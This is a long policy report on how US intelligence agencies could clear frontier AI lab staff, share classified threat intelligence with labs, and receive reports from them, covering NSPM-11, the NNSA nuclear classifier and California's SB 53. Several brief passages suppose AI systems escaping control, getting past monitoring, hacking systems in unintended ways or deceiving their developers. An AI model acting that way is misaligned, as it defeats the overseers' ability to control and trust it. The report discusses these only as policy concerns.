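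Until a lab has its own room for classified material, its cleared staff must go to a government building or another company's facility to read a report. They cannot take the report back to the office or type what they remember into an ordinary company laptop. The trip is a nuisance when the report is a warning that the head of security can act on with one decision. But if it is a list of technical clues that engineers must compare with millions of log entries, these restrictions may make it unusable.

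### Foreign owners and investors

DCSA also has to decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning that a foreign interest could use its stake to get access to secrets or influence classified work. The company must disclose significant foreign shareholders, as well as foreign directors, debts and income.

AI labs have raised sums that few American investors could supply alone. SoftBank of Japan is among OpenAI's largest backers, and sovereign funds from Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic. These investments don't rule out a facility clearance. If a foreign investor has no board seat and no special rights, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. If it has a seat or real control, the lab needs a formal agreement, which can require independent directors approved by the government and a committee that oversees security.

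Companies told MITRE that completing and maintaining the disclosure form took months, that review and mitigation commonly took 40 weeks or more, and that final approval of some agreements took years. DCSA aims to vet 90% of cases within 14 days of receiving the package and to put any required safeguards in place within an average of 45 days. These targets are so much shorter than the times companies reported that a lab would be unwise to plan around them.

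Labs' ownership also changes faster than a typical defence contractor's. Each large funding round can alter a lab's ownership disclosures, and MITRE heard that reporting a change can lock a company's file in DCSA's system and delay other requests. The public has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since it listed on the stock market in November 2026, though small holdings matter much less to DCSA than a block of shares with board rights.

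Some technology companies avoid the problem by putting classified work in a subsidiary with its own board and security staff. This works for a contractor, since the secrets can stay with the team doing the work, but less well for a lab under threat. The people guarding the lab's model weights work for the parent company, which is kept separate from the classified information.

### Citizenship

Only US citizens, including naturalised ones, can hold a security clearance, so a permanent resident who has worked at a lab for ten years cannot apply. LawAI notes that immigrants make up a large share of America's top AI talent, but leaves the problem of clearing them to future research.

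The think tank MacroPolo traced the backgrounds of researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, about 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and many of those researchers will since have naturalised. The figures also include universities, not just companies. Even so, a lab that picked its best engineer for each critical system would probably find that several could not apply for a clearance.

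A non-citizen with rare skills can sometimes receive a limited access authorisation. It goes no higher than Secret, applies to a specific government need, and normally excludes intelligence information, which is what a lab would want to share. The citizenship rule can also exclude lab leaders such as Demis Hassabis, who is British and runs Google DeepMind from London. Britain has its own clearances and close intelligence ties with Washington, but an American agency would still have to approve the release of each secret to him.

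### Vetting everyone, clearing a few

Labs also have reason to check the backgrounds of staff who never hear a classified briefing, because an employee who can copy model weights is a target for bribery or blackmail. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they joined.

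In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that federal agencies design screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, as part of a plan to protect AI systems from the most capable states. Separately, he wants faster security clearances, but only for key industry personnel who need to receive classified information.

He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for the screening. Before anyone can enter sensitive parts of a nuclear plant unescorted, the operator must confirm their identity, check their criminal, credit and employment history, and arrange a psychological assessment. Foreign nationals can pass, provided the operator verifies their immigration status. A similar scheme would let a lab screen every engineer with access to its weights, including those ineligible for a clearance.

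Such a scheme needs legal protection. American employers generally may not reject applicants because of their citizenship or national origin unless a law or government contract requires it, and a company that screened its Chinese-born staff more closely could face a lawsuit. Nevo therefore suggests exceptions in employment law. Private background checks also miss anything that only an intelligence agency knows, such as an applicant's past contact with a foreign spy. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 lists help with personnel vetting among the services that agencies may offer to willing companies, but it does not specify what an agency would tell a lab about an applicant who caused concern. Recommending against hiring without giving reasons would protect the agency's sources, but the applicant would have no way to correct a mistake.

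Congress has tended to treat the two measures together. According to an earlier ClearanceJobs article, the Intelligence Authorization Act requires an AI security playbook that covers the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions. The article presents cleared staff as necessary for any secure AI programme, which overstates the need at a lab that only wants to prevent theft. Requiring clearances for everyone who works with the weights would exclude many of the people who built the models, and the checks that matter most for preventing theft can be done without giving staff access to classified information.

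### Ways to shorten the wait

Expedited clearances would follow the normal process with priority. LawAI suggests paying for more investigators, running reviews at the same time, and making agencies honour one another's decisions. Someone who already holds a clearance can wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it, even when the new job needs a lower level. Prioritising a few dozen lab employees would take few resources, but every other applicant in the queue would wait a little longer.

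An interim clearance, which the rules now call temporary eligibility, lets a person start work before the investigation ends if an early review of the file raises no concerns. LawAI's experts thought it could save several months, but some agencies restrict interim holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. According to *Extended a Contingent Offer on a Cleared Req*, another guide from the job board, an interim clearance lasts at most one year unless the agency extends it, and an employee cannot appeal if the agency withdraws it. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people undergoing vetting start work before the final decision. But that figure includes many government jobs that involve no secrets, and it is based on reports from only about half of agencies.

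A one-time read-in, for which the recipient first signs a secrecy agreement, is quicker than a clearance. In 2018, federal agencies used read-ins to brief state election officials whose clearances had not yet come through. A presidential order also allows agency heads to disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency that threatens life or the homeland. Both routes work for an occasional warning to a chief executive, but they work poorly for an investigation that lasts for weeks and produces new classified information every day.

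The Department of Homeland Security has a programme that is closer to what labs need. It sponsors clearances for people at companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, so that officials can brief them about threats even if the company has no classified contract. The government does not list AI labs as a separate critical sector, but they could plausibly qualify under information technology. However, according to the federal rule that MITRE quotes, approval under the programme does not count as a facility clearance, so a lab could be briefed on a threat and still have no approved place to store the report.

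Granting clearances in advance would eliminate the wait during an emergency. LawAI proposes a national AI reserve corps, a pool of experts who go through the clearance process, train together and stay in their ordinary jobs until the government calls them. It found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. Secret clearances take several more months, and Top Secret clearances with access to compartmented intelligence take from six months to over a year. An agency that began recruiting after an AI system escaped could still be processing applications when the emergency ended.

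Frontier labs would be an obvious source of reservists. LawAI counts hundreds of people there who work on safety, alignment and security, but existing law makes it hard for the government to borrow them. One of the main federal schemes for lending staff to the government excludes people from for-profit companies. Temporary advisers can serve up to 130 days a year while their employer keeps paying them, but criminal law still forbids them to take part in matters that directly affect their own financial interests. OpenAI's engineers would understand its models better than almost anyone else, but one who owns shares in the company might need a waiver to help the government contain an OpenAI model.

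NSPM-11 adopted part of this idea. Section 5(b) gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to begin, but not necessarily finish, setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the memorandum does not explain the mechanism. The section also does not mention clearances, and the reserve would be of little use without them.

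Reservists would also help the government more than they would help their employers. A lab engineer who learned of a threat while serving in the reserve could not tell colleagues about it without permission. If officials want the lab itself to act, they still have to clear someone for their job at the lab.

### A lab with eight cleared people

Suppose a lab with 4,000 employees clears eight of them: the chief executive, the head of security, the scientist in charge of weapons risks, and five engineers. An intelligence agency then discovers that a foreign service has tampered with a program the lab uses to copy models between data centres. Officials brief the eight in a federal building because the lab has no secure room.

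Agency officials tell each person only what their job requires. The chief executive hears which country is responsible and how serious the agency thinks the theft would be, because only the chief executive can decide to take a data centre offline. The head of security learns how the attackers got in, and two of the engineers learn which technical traces to look for. The weapons scientist has the same clearance but is not invited, because software theft is outside that job. The next section covers how agencies decide what to pass on.

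The engineer who maintains the copying program is an Indian citizen on a work visa, and the repair needs that engineer. The head of security has several options:

- Order the program's replacement without giving a reason. This works if the job is simple, but an engineer who does not know about the tampering may restore the infected version from a backup. An unusual order can also give away part of the secret.
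- Assign a cleared engineer, who may need days to understand unfamiliar code.
- Ask the agency for a tear line saying only that this program is unsafe and which version to remove. This is usually the best answer, provided someone at the agency can approve it the same night.
- Order a general search of all recently changed software, without naming the program. If the uncleared staff find the tampering themselves, they can discuss what they found freely. The search will take longer.

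The weapons scientist faces a harder version of the problem. Suppose an agency tells the scientist which step in making a pathogen has stopped a foreign programme. To train the lab's safety filter to block questions about that step, the filter team would need examples, which would be stored on ordinary company servers and together would point to the secret. The scientist could instead ask the team to block a much wider range of questions, which would hide the sensitive step but also block legitimate biologists' questions.

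The lab can reduce these problems by choosing whom to clear based on the systems they maintain rather than their rank. It should clear at least two people for each critical system, since engineers go on holiday and change jobs, and a replacement could wait eight months for a clearance. It should also agree in advance with the agency on a set of instructions, such as replacing keys or isolating a server, that cleared staff may give without explanation. Clearing more people would help only up to a point, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and an agency that fears leaks may share less with all of them.

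### What the employee gives up

A cleared employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for life. Publishing a classified fact is an offence even after a newspaper has printed it, and so is confirming that the newspaper was right. An employee with access to compartmented intelligence must also submit writing on related subjects to the government before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book he had published without this review, even though the government did not claim in that case that the book contained secrets.

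This burden is unusually heavy for researchers. A scientist who writes papers about AI and biological weapons might have to send drafts to officials and wait for approval. After a classified briefing, even a sentence based on public sources becomes risky, because it is hard to prove where an idea came from. At some labs, the staff who speak out most about AI risk may be the least willing to accept a clearance, which also matters for dissent inside the companies.

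The government can also take a clearance away. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have generally declined to review the merits of such decisions. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's civilian cyber defence agency who had contradicted him about the 2020 election. He also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. An administration could likewise suspend the clearances of staff at a lab whose chief executive opposed it.

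How much that threat would hurt depends on what the lab does with its clearances. A lab that uses them only to receive warnings would lose a source of information. One that also sells models for classified work would lose revenue too, and the employees could lose their jobs. A lab can limit the damage by keeping its basic security independent of classified briefings and by requiring clearances only for safety posts that need them.

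### Hiring people who used to have access

Labs can also hire some of the same expertise. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired former US intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, according to a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the companies' plans (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Former policy officials have also moved to the labs, which raises different questions about influence.

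A former counter-intelligence officer knows how foreign intelligence services approach employees, what a fake career history looks like, and which behaviour deserves a closer look. This knowledge doesn't depend on access to current secrets. The officer can design interviews for job applicants, restrict access to parts of the building, and advise an engineer worried about a strangely generous offer of consulting work. This addresses much of the insider problem immediately, without requiring a facility clearance or excluding foreign staff.

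However, the officer's access to secrets ended with the government job. An old clearance does not entitle its holder to new intelligence, and former colleagues who passed some on as a favour would be breaking the law. LawAI notes that an officer who has had no access for more than two years needs a new clearance, though the earlier approval may speed it up. Someone hired soon after leaving an agency can return to classified briefings sooner if the lab has a sponsor. Former officers are therefore the easiest candidates for a lab's first few clearances, but most lack the technical skills for jobs such as repairing a training cluster, so the lab would still need to clear some of its engineers.

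## Sharing classified threat intelligence with the labs

Lab employees with clearances can act only on what intelligence agencies choose to tell them. The agencies collect secrets mainly to inform the government, and every warning to a company risks exposing how they collect them. The agencies therefore decide case by case what to share and how much to remove first.

### From an intercepted message to a blocked email

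Suppose the NSA intercepts messages between two officers of a foreign intelligence service. The officers are preparing fake job offers for engineers at an American lab, with links that install spyware. The messages contain the lab's name, the names of two engineers and the three web addresses the officers plan to use.

An NSA analyst marks a report Top Secret to protect its source, although the three web addresses in it would reveal nothing about that source on their own.

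The agency must now weigh the risk to its source. If the lab blocks all three addresses before the first email goes out, the officers will wonder who knew. Once a dozen emails have gone out, any security company could have spotted the addresses, so a warning reveals less about the source. The agency can wait until then, but an engineer may click first. It can also hide the three addresses among fifty others in a general notice, or look for them in a source that isn't secret. If an allied service supplied the messages, that service must agree to any release.

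US policy leans towards warning the target of a cyber threat. In a 2013 executive order, President Obama directed the heads of intelligence, justice and homeland security to quickly produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific American targets and deliver them to those targets. The order also required them to protect their sources, so analysts still have to weigh that against warning the target.

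The result is often a tear line, a version of the intelligence that everyone on the lab's security team can read without a clearance. Here it might state that a foreign government is sending false job offers to AI engineers, and that labs should block three addresses and search their mail for them. It would leave out the country and the NSA's method.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes how such a tear line could be shared. The intelligence agency sends it to a single lead agency, which passes it to the labs' security teams. The labs search for traces of the attack and report what they find, even if they find nothing. The lead agency then removes the labs' names, sends the combined results to the intelligence agencies, and gives more detail to any lab that found a trace. The negative reports are useful because they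 can show that a campaign reached only one lab out of five, in which case the attacker probably had a specific aim there.

In this example, the lab's security team finds that one engineer opened the link. They isolate the laptop, replace the engineer's access keys and check whether anyone used the old ones to reach the model weights. This could take an afternoon if the tear line arrives in time.

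### Where warnings fail

Sometimes the agencies have nothing to pass on. They collect information according to a ranked list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, and Mitch and colleagues want the government to check that threats to AI labs rank high enough. NSPM-11 makes foreign AI technology a priority for collection, but an agency could comply by studying what Chinese labs build without looking for spies inside American ones. Companies may also be the first to discover some of the most serious threats. OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026 and referred the case to the FBI, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

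Even when an agency has a report, over-classification can keep it from the lab. Officials have reason to mark documents too high, because releasing too much can end a career and over-classifying rarely has consequences for them. Preparing a version for outsiders takes extra work, and until someone does it, the whole report keeps the marking of its most sensitive part.

Delays in sharing do similar damage. Verizon found in its 2015 report on data breaches that three-quarters of the attacks it studied spread from the first victim to the second within a day, and more than 40% within an hour. If an agency takes a week to approve a tear line for the other labs, the attack will often have reached them already.

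A timely warning can also be too vague to act on. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to report that Russian hackers had got into its network. The technical contractor who took the call wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. He searched briefly, found nothing, and left several of the agent's calls unreturned over the following months. The committee didn't bring in outside specialists until April 2016. The FBI had correctly identified the victim and the attacker, but it had no trusted contact at the committee and gave the contractor too little evidence to persuade him.

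A more detailed briefing can also fail, because the cleared people who hear it can't explain it to the engineers who would fix the problem. How much this matters depends on the kind of intelligence. Mitch and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and the table shows how each applies to a lab.

| Kind | Example | Who can use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A foreign government has decided to steal American model weights | Executives setting security budgets | It may come from a highly placed source |
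| Operational | Its service approaches engineers through fake recruiters, then copies their access keys | Security managers | Removing the source often removes the useful detail |
| Tactical | Three web addresses and a file name | Security engineers | It goes out of date within days |

Classified briefings work well for strategic intelligence, because a chief executive can double the security budget without explaining why. A tear line suits tactical intelligence, little of which is secret once an analyst separates it from its source. Operational intelligence is the hardest to share, because engineers need to understand the attacker's method to defend against it, and the method may identify the source.

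The government may be sharing too much of the wrong kind of intelligence. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that it concentrates on tactical data, which companies can mostly get for themselves, and neglects the assessments that would help executives make decisions. Other interviewees complained that the information was sometimes irrelevant and that they had to deal with too many agencies. These are the impressions of a few people, but audits of earlier programmes suggest similar problems.

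### The record in cyber defence

Since 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, has run a programme called Automated Indicator Sharing. It sends technical clues, such as the internet addresses that attackers use, directly between organisations' computers. In mid-2018 about 190 organisations outside the federal government were connected, but only six were contributing information.

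The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security audited the programme in 2020 and found that more organisations had joined and the volume of clues had grown, but that CISA had made little progress in improving their quality. The auditors blamed the small number of contributors and a shortage of staff, among other things. Mitch and colleagues cite this audit as a warning against assuming that a new platform will improve security. A second audit, in 2024, found that the number of clues shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. This dependence on a single agency makes the programme a weak foundation for protecting the labs.

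An older programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, dealt with the secrecy problem more cleverly. The government gave classified descriptions of attacks to a few internet and security companies with cleared staff and secure equipment. Those companies filtered their customers' traffic, which protected the customers without revealing what the government knew about the attacks. But when the inspector general audited the programme in 2014, only about 40 critical infrastructure companies had joined. The auditors also found that officials reviewed the material by hand, which made its quality uneven.

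This design might suit AI labs better than it suited the power companies and banks of 2014. Labs rent much of their computing power from large cloud companies, and Mitch and colleagues report that Microsoft and Google already take part in classified sharing. A cloud company could block an attack on a lab's rented computers without briefing anyone at the lab, but it could not stop an engineer from giving a password to a fake recruiter.

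Companies seem to rely fairly little on government programmes for threat intelligence. In a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey, cited by Mitch and colleagues, between 15% and 18% of security staff whose organisations used threat intelligence named a government programme as their main source. Another 17% named an industry sharing group. The survey is old, and a company may still value a source it doesn't rank first. But the results suggest that a large company with a good security team gets most of its warnings elsewhere.

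CISA has a better record with its warnings about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security researchers and companies tip off the agency when criminals have broken into an organisation, and it tries to reach the victim before the criminals lock anything. It gave more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. Each concerns a named victim and an attack in progress, and the tips usually aren't classified, so the victim's technicians can hear everything.

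None of these figures measures how many attacks the sharing prevented, and in 2023 GAO criticised the national cybersecurity strategy for lacking measures of how well information sharing worked. The programmes also served hundreds of organisations whose abilities varied widely, whereas an agency that wanted to warn the frontier labs would need to know perhaps a dozen people. That should make participation easier, but it may not make warnings more timely, because the slow part is the agency's own decision about what to release.

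### What Anthropic, CSET and RAND asked for

Anthropic (2025) made the clearest request from a lab in a letter sent on 6 March to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had invited ideas for a national AI plan. Anthropic asked for "classified and unclassified communication channels" between the labs and the intelligence agencies, to share ordinary cyber intelligence and what either side noticed about the malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors. It also asked the government to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals".

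Anthropic also asked the agencies to make rival countries' AI development a top intelligence priority and to monitor it jointly with the labs and with Five Eyes partners, the English-speaking allies who share intelligence with the United States. In the letter, Anthropic linked all its requests to U.S. export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It argued that the theft of a single frontier model would give China what those chips had been used to make.

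Anthropic did not specify how many people it wanted cleared, to what level, or which agency should run the channels. It also had a commercial interest, since better intelligence would protect its property at public expense. That interest is a reason to ask what labs would do in return, though it doesn't make the request wrong.

CSET asked for less, accepting that some intelligence would remain too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods. It pointed out that agencies could still teach labs what they know about running secure buildings and networks. This is sensible, since such advice does not depend on intercepted messages or go out of date quickly. CSET also proposed using existing bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could act as a point of contact for the agencies. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA group that has already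 rehearsed AI incidents with companies, could share more intelligence with labs.

More ambitiously, CSET raised the idea of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Companies in one industry use an ISAC to exchange warnings with each other and with the government. Anthropic had suggested channels modelled on these centers, and the Trump administration included one for AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's letter.

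Mitch and colleagues were more cautious about building a new center. They advised the government to first ask the labs what they needed, and suggested that a special group inside the information technology industry's existing ISAC might be enough. They also proposed making one agency the labs' single contact. Others had suggested CAISI, but Mitch and colleagues thought CISA or the NSA might be better suited to work that depends on intelligence. To share secret material, they proposed either clearing selected staff or writing tear lines, and noted that clearances allow closer cooperation but limit whom the recipients can tell.

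They present intelligence sharing as part of the weakest of four ways to improve security at the labs:

- A law could impose security standards on developers of high-risk models, with inspections and fines.
- The government could buy AI only from developers that met its security standards.
- An industry body could certify companies that followed common rules.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with the government offering intelligence, testing and help with vetting.

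Mitch and colleagues rate the last option low on security and on the likelihood that companies would comply, but best on limiting the burden on industry. A lab that received excellent warnings could still decide that acting on them cost too much. The ratings are their judgements, based on interviews and case studies of seven American security regimes, so they do not measure how much intelligence sharing alone would help.

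### What NSPM-11 requires

The Trump administration chose something close to the fourth option. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gives the task to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center, and all four must consult the president's science and technology assistant. They had until 3 October 2026, 120 days after 5 June, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The section singles out the danger of malicious distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains a rival model on the answers.

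The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like the support that defence contractors receive.

The officials must develop partnerships, but every item on the list is optional, so they could meet the deadline with a few joint exercises and never share a classified report. Security clearances, which Anthropic had asked for, are not on the list. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring also stresses that the effort is voluntary. Labs can refuse to take part, but they cannot demand a place, because the memorandum by its terms creates no legally enforceable rights.

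The choice of officials is odd because the four include neither the FBI's director nor the homeland security secretary, although CISA and the FBI have the most experience of warning companies. The memorandum also requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so labs may still face the confusion over contacts that RAND's interviewees described. The Secretary of War, who is one of the four, heads a department in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and that a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Anthropic, the lab that asked most explicitly for a classified channel, may therefore find it hard to get one from the Pentagon. However, the memorandum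 lets an agency that must end a company's contracts grant a waiver of up to a year for sharing threat intelligence.

### What the agencies have done since

The NSA was working with labs well before NSPM-11 set a presidential deadline for doing so. The agency created the AI Security Center in 2023 inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors and security companies. By September 2024, the wider center had more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies as partners, and its head told The Washington Times (2024) that she was forming a smaller number of partnerships with the big frontier companies. She said the aim was to tell them what the NSA knew about states that were targeting or misusing AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity.

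Progress since June is hard to judge from outside. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described "a lot of conversations" with frontier companies but named none of them. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish whether the new arrangement for testing unreleased models was fully working. He said more about the agency's wish for access to all the labs' models than about what it would give the labs. The 3 October deadline passed without a public list of partners. That may mean little, since companies and agencies both have reasons to keep such arrangements quiet, and the memorandum ordered a classified annex.

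The best public example of intelligence reaching the labs is the joint advisory on distillation that the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued on 8 September. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. According to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026), the six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and their methods included buying premium subscriptions in bulk, using unofficial resellers and extracting a model's written reasoning.

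This was operational intelligence that everyone at a lab could read. An engineer who knows that the copying is done through resellers can look for many accounts that pay the same way and send similar questions. Naming the companies also supports decisions that executives would hesitate to make on suspicion alone, such as closing a large customer's account.

But the advisory came late. According to Santage, the agencies dated the campaigns to at least the end of 2024, about 20 months before they published it. The White House had accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, as Government Executive reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), and Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February. The agencies may have warned the labs privately much sooner. On the public record, though, the labs knew much of this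 before the government published it, and they probably supplied some of the evidence.

Late in 2026 the NSA issued another warning, this time because AI companies had told it about discoveries that weakened some of the encryption in current use. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to stronger methods and to isolate systems they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" but could not yet give all the details, Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported. Like readers of a tear line, his customers knew what to do without knowing exactly why. They could act because NIST had already published new encryption standards.

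The administration has added other channels but has not made clear how they fit together. Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry for finding and repairing software flaws. In *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compares it to the AI ISAC promised in the 2025 plan. Jay Clayton is one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships under section 4(c). He also advises the president on the federal role in AI as head of the Super Intelligence Force, and in that job he could propose the single point of contact that RAND recommended.

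### How nuclear secrets became a filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which tests Anthropic's models, has found a way to use secret information to improve a lab's safeguards without sharing it with the lab. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. A lab therefore cannot check whether its model gives good advice on building a bomb just by hiring a few physicists. Without access to the secret material, its staff would not know which answers were right, and they might break the law by writing the right ones down.

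In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), placing a version of its model Claude in a Top Secret computing environment where the agency's specialists could question it and compare its answers with what they knew. They did the same with newer models over the following year. Anthropic's engineers did not need to see the classified comparisons.

The testing showed whether a model was dangerous, but it did not help Anthropic recognise dangerous users. For that, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators, topics and technical details that distinguish a conversation about weapons from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency restricted who could have the list but kept it unclassified, so uncleared engineers could work with it on ordinary company computers.

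The engineers used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. They tested it on several hundred artificial conversations, so they did not have to show customers' messages to the government. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was about 96%.

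Those figures are encouraging but need some care. They imply that about three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying, whereas nearly all real conversations are harmless. A program that raises no false alarms in 100 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even a much lower rate would produce thousands of false alarms across millions of conversations.

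Anthropic began by using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations. Anthropic reduced the problem by having a second system review related conversations together, which made it clear that people were asking because of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had been trying out dangerous questions without knowing it was running.

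The NNSA never had to explain why each indicator was on the list, so Anthropic cannot tell whether the list is complete. It must go back to the agency when a new model or a new line of questioning makes the list out of date. Sceptics also question how much danger there was, since a model trained on public text should know few nuclear secrets. The classifier could still be useful for detecting people who seek help with nuclear weapons, whether or not Claude could have provided it.

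Other agencies could copy this method for chemical and biological weapons. It would be harder to apply in biology, because many legitimate researchers ask about the same organisms and techniques that a weapons programme would use. It would work even less well against spies. A list of indicators for a bomb can stay useful for years because the physics doesn't change, but a foreign intelligence service that finds its web addresses blocked will register new ones the same day.

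The NNSA also had an easier decision than the analyst with the intercepted messages. Its list contains general knowledge about what makes a weapon work. A foreign government that obtained it would learn little about American spying, but would learn far more from a list that singled out the step at which one country's programme had stalled.

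## Reporting from the labs to security agencies

Anthropic's nuclear classifier allowed it to identify accounts whose owners seemed to want help with a weapon, but no federal law requires the company to tell anyone about them. Labs also have no federal duty to report most of what they learn about their models, their users and the people trying to steal from them, so security agencies hear about these things when a lab decides to share them.

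### What would flow upward

Agencies would want five kinds of information from a lab.

| Information | How sensitive it is | What reaches the federal government now |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results, such as scores on hacking or virology tests | Low for a score, very high for a transcript that contains working instructions | A good deal, through CAISI's voluntary testing |
| Results from models used only inside the company | High commercially, since they show rivals how far ahead the lab is | Little; the voluntary agreements do not clearly cover these models |
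| Suspicious users | High, because of customers' identities and private conversations | Whatever the lab chooses to report |
| Signs of theft | High, since they show other attackers where the defences are weak | Whatever the lab chooses to report, with legal protection for technical clues |
| Loss-of-control incidents | High, because of lawsuits, bad publicity and details of how a model got past monitoring | Whatever the lab chooses to report |

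Capability results reach security agencies most readily, mainly because government staff produce many of them. Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* that CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing. Its agreements also allow assessments after release, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

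*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the government early access to their flagship models. The documents that Google and xAI published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not mention sharing information with the government. Both companies signed new agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026.

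Internal models are harder for a lab to discuss. A monthly figure for how much a model speeds up the company's research would let a competitor estimate when to expect the next product, and it could move the share price of a listed company. That figure may be the most useful number the lab has for a government worried about loss of control.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. A scientist whose account is closed can switch to another company's model or run a free one on a private computer, and no agency will know unless Anthropic passes on the name. Privacy law complicates such reporting. If the Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers chatbots, a lab can voluntarily give the government the contents of a customer's conversations only in limited cases,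 such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

Companies tend to report theft when they want help, as OpenAI did when it took the hidden recording device to the FBI. They have less reason to report a loss-of-control incident, because the FBI cannot arrest a model and the lab is the most likely defendant. The accord the White House and the labs signed in September 2026 asks companies to ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. But it calls for an internal team and an outside auditor to report to a committee of the company's own board, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

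California requires more reporting than the federal government does. Its transparency law, SB 53, obliges large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, but a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely counts even if nobody is hurt. State officials may forward incident reports to the federal government, so a federal agency could learn of a rogue model through California.

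### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June called for a federal channel through which labs could report one item in the table, capability results, and only those about hacking. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the channel.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing the hacking ability of different models. Keeping it secret has some value, because a public test would show which attacks the government fears, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The agencies then had to set the score, or another measure of their choice, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's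 science adviser and the head of CISA.

The third piece is a voluntary framework. A lab may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the lab may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The lab and the government may also choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their weaknesses before criminals get a similar model.

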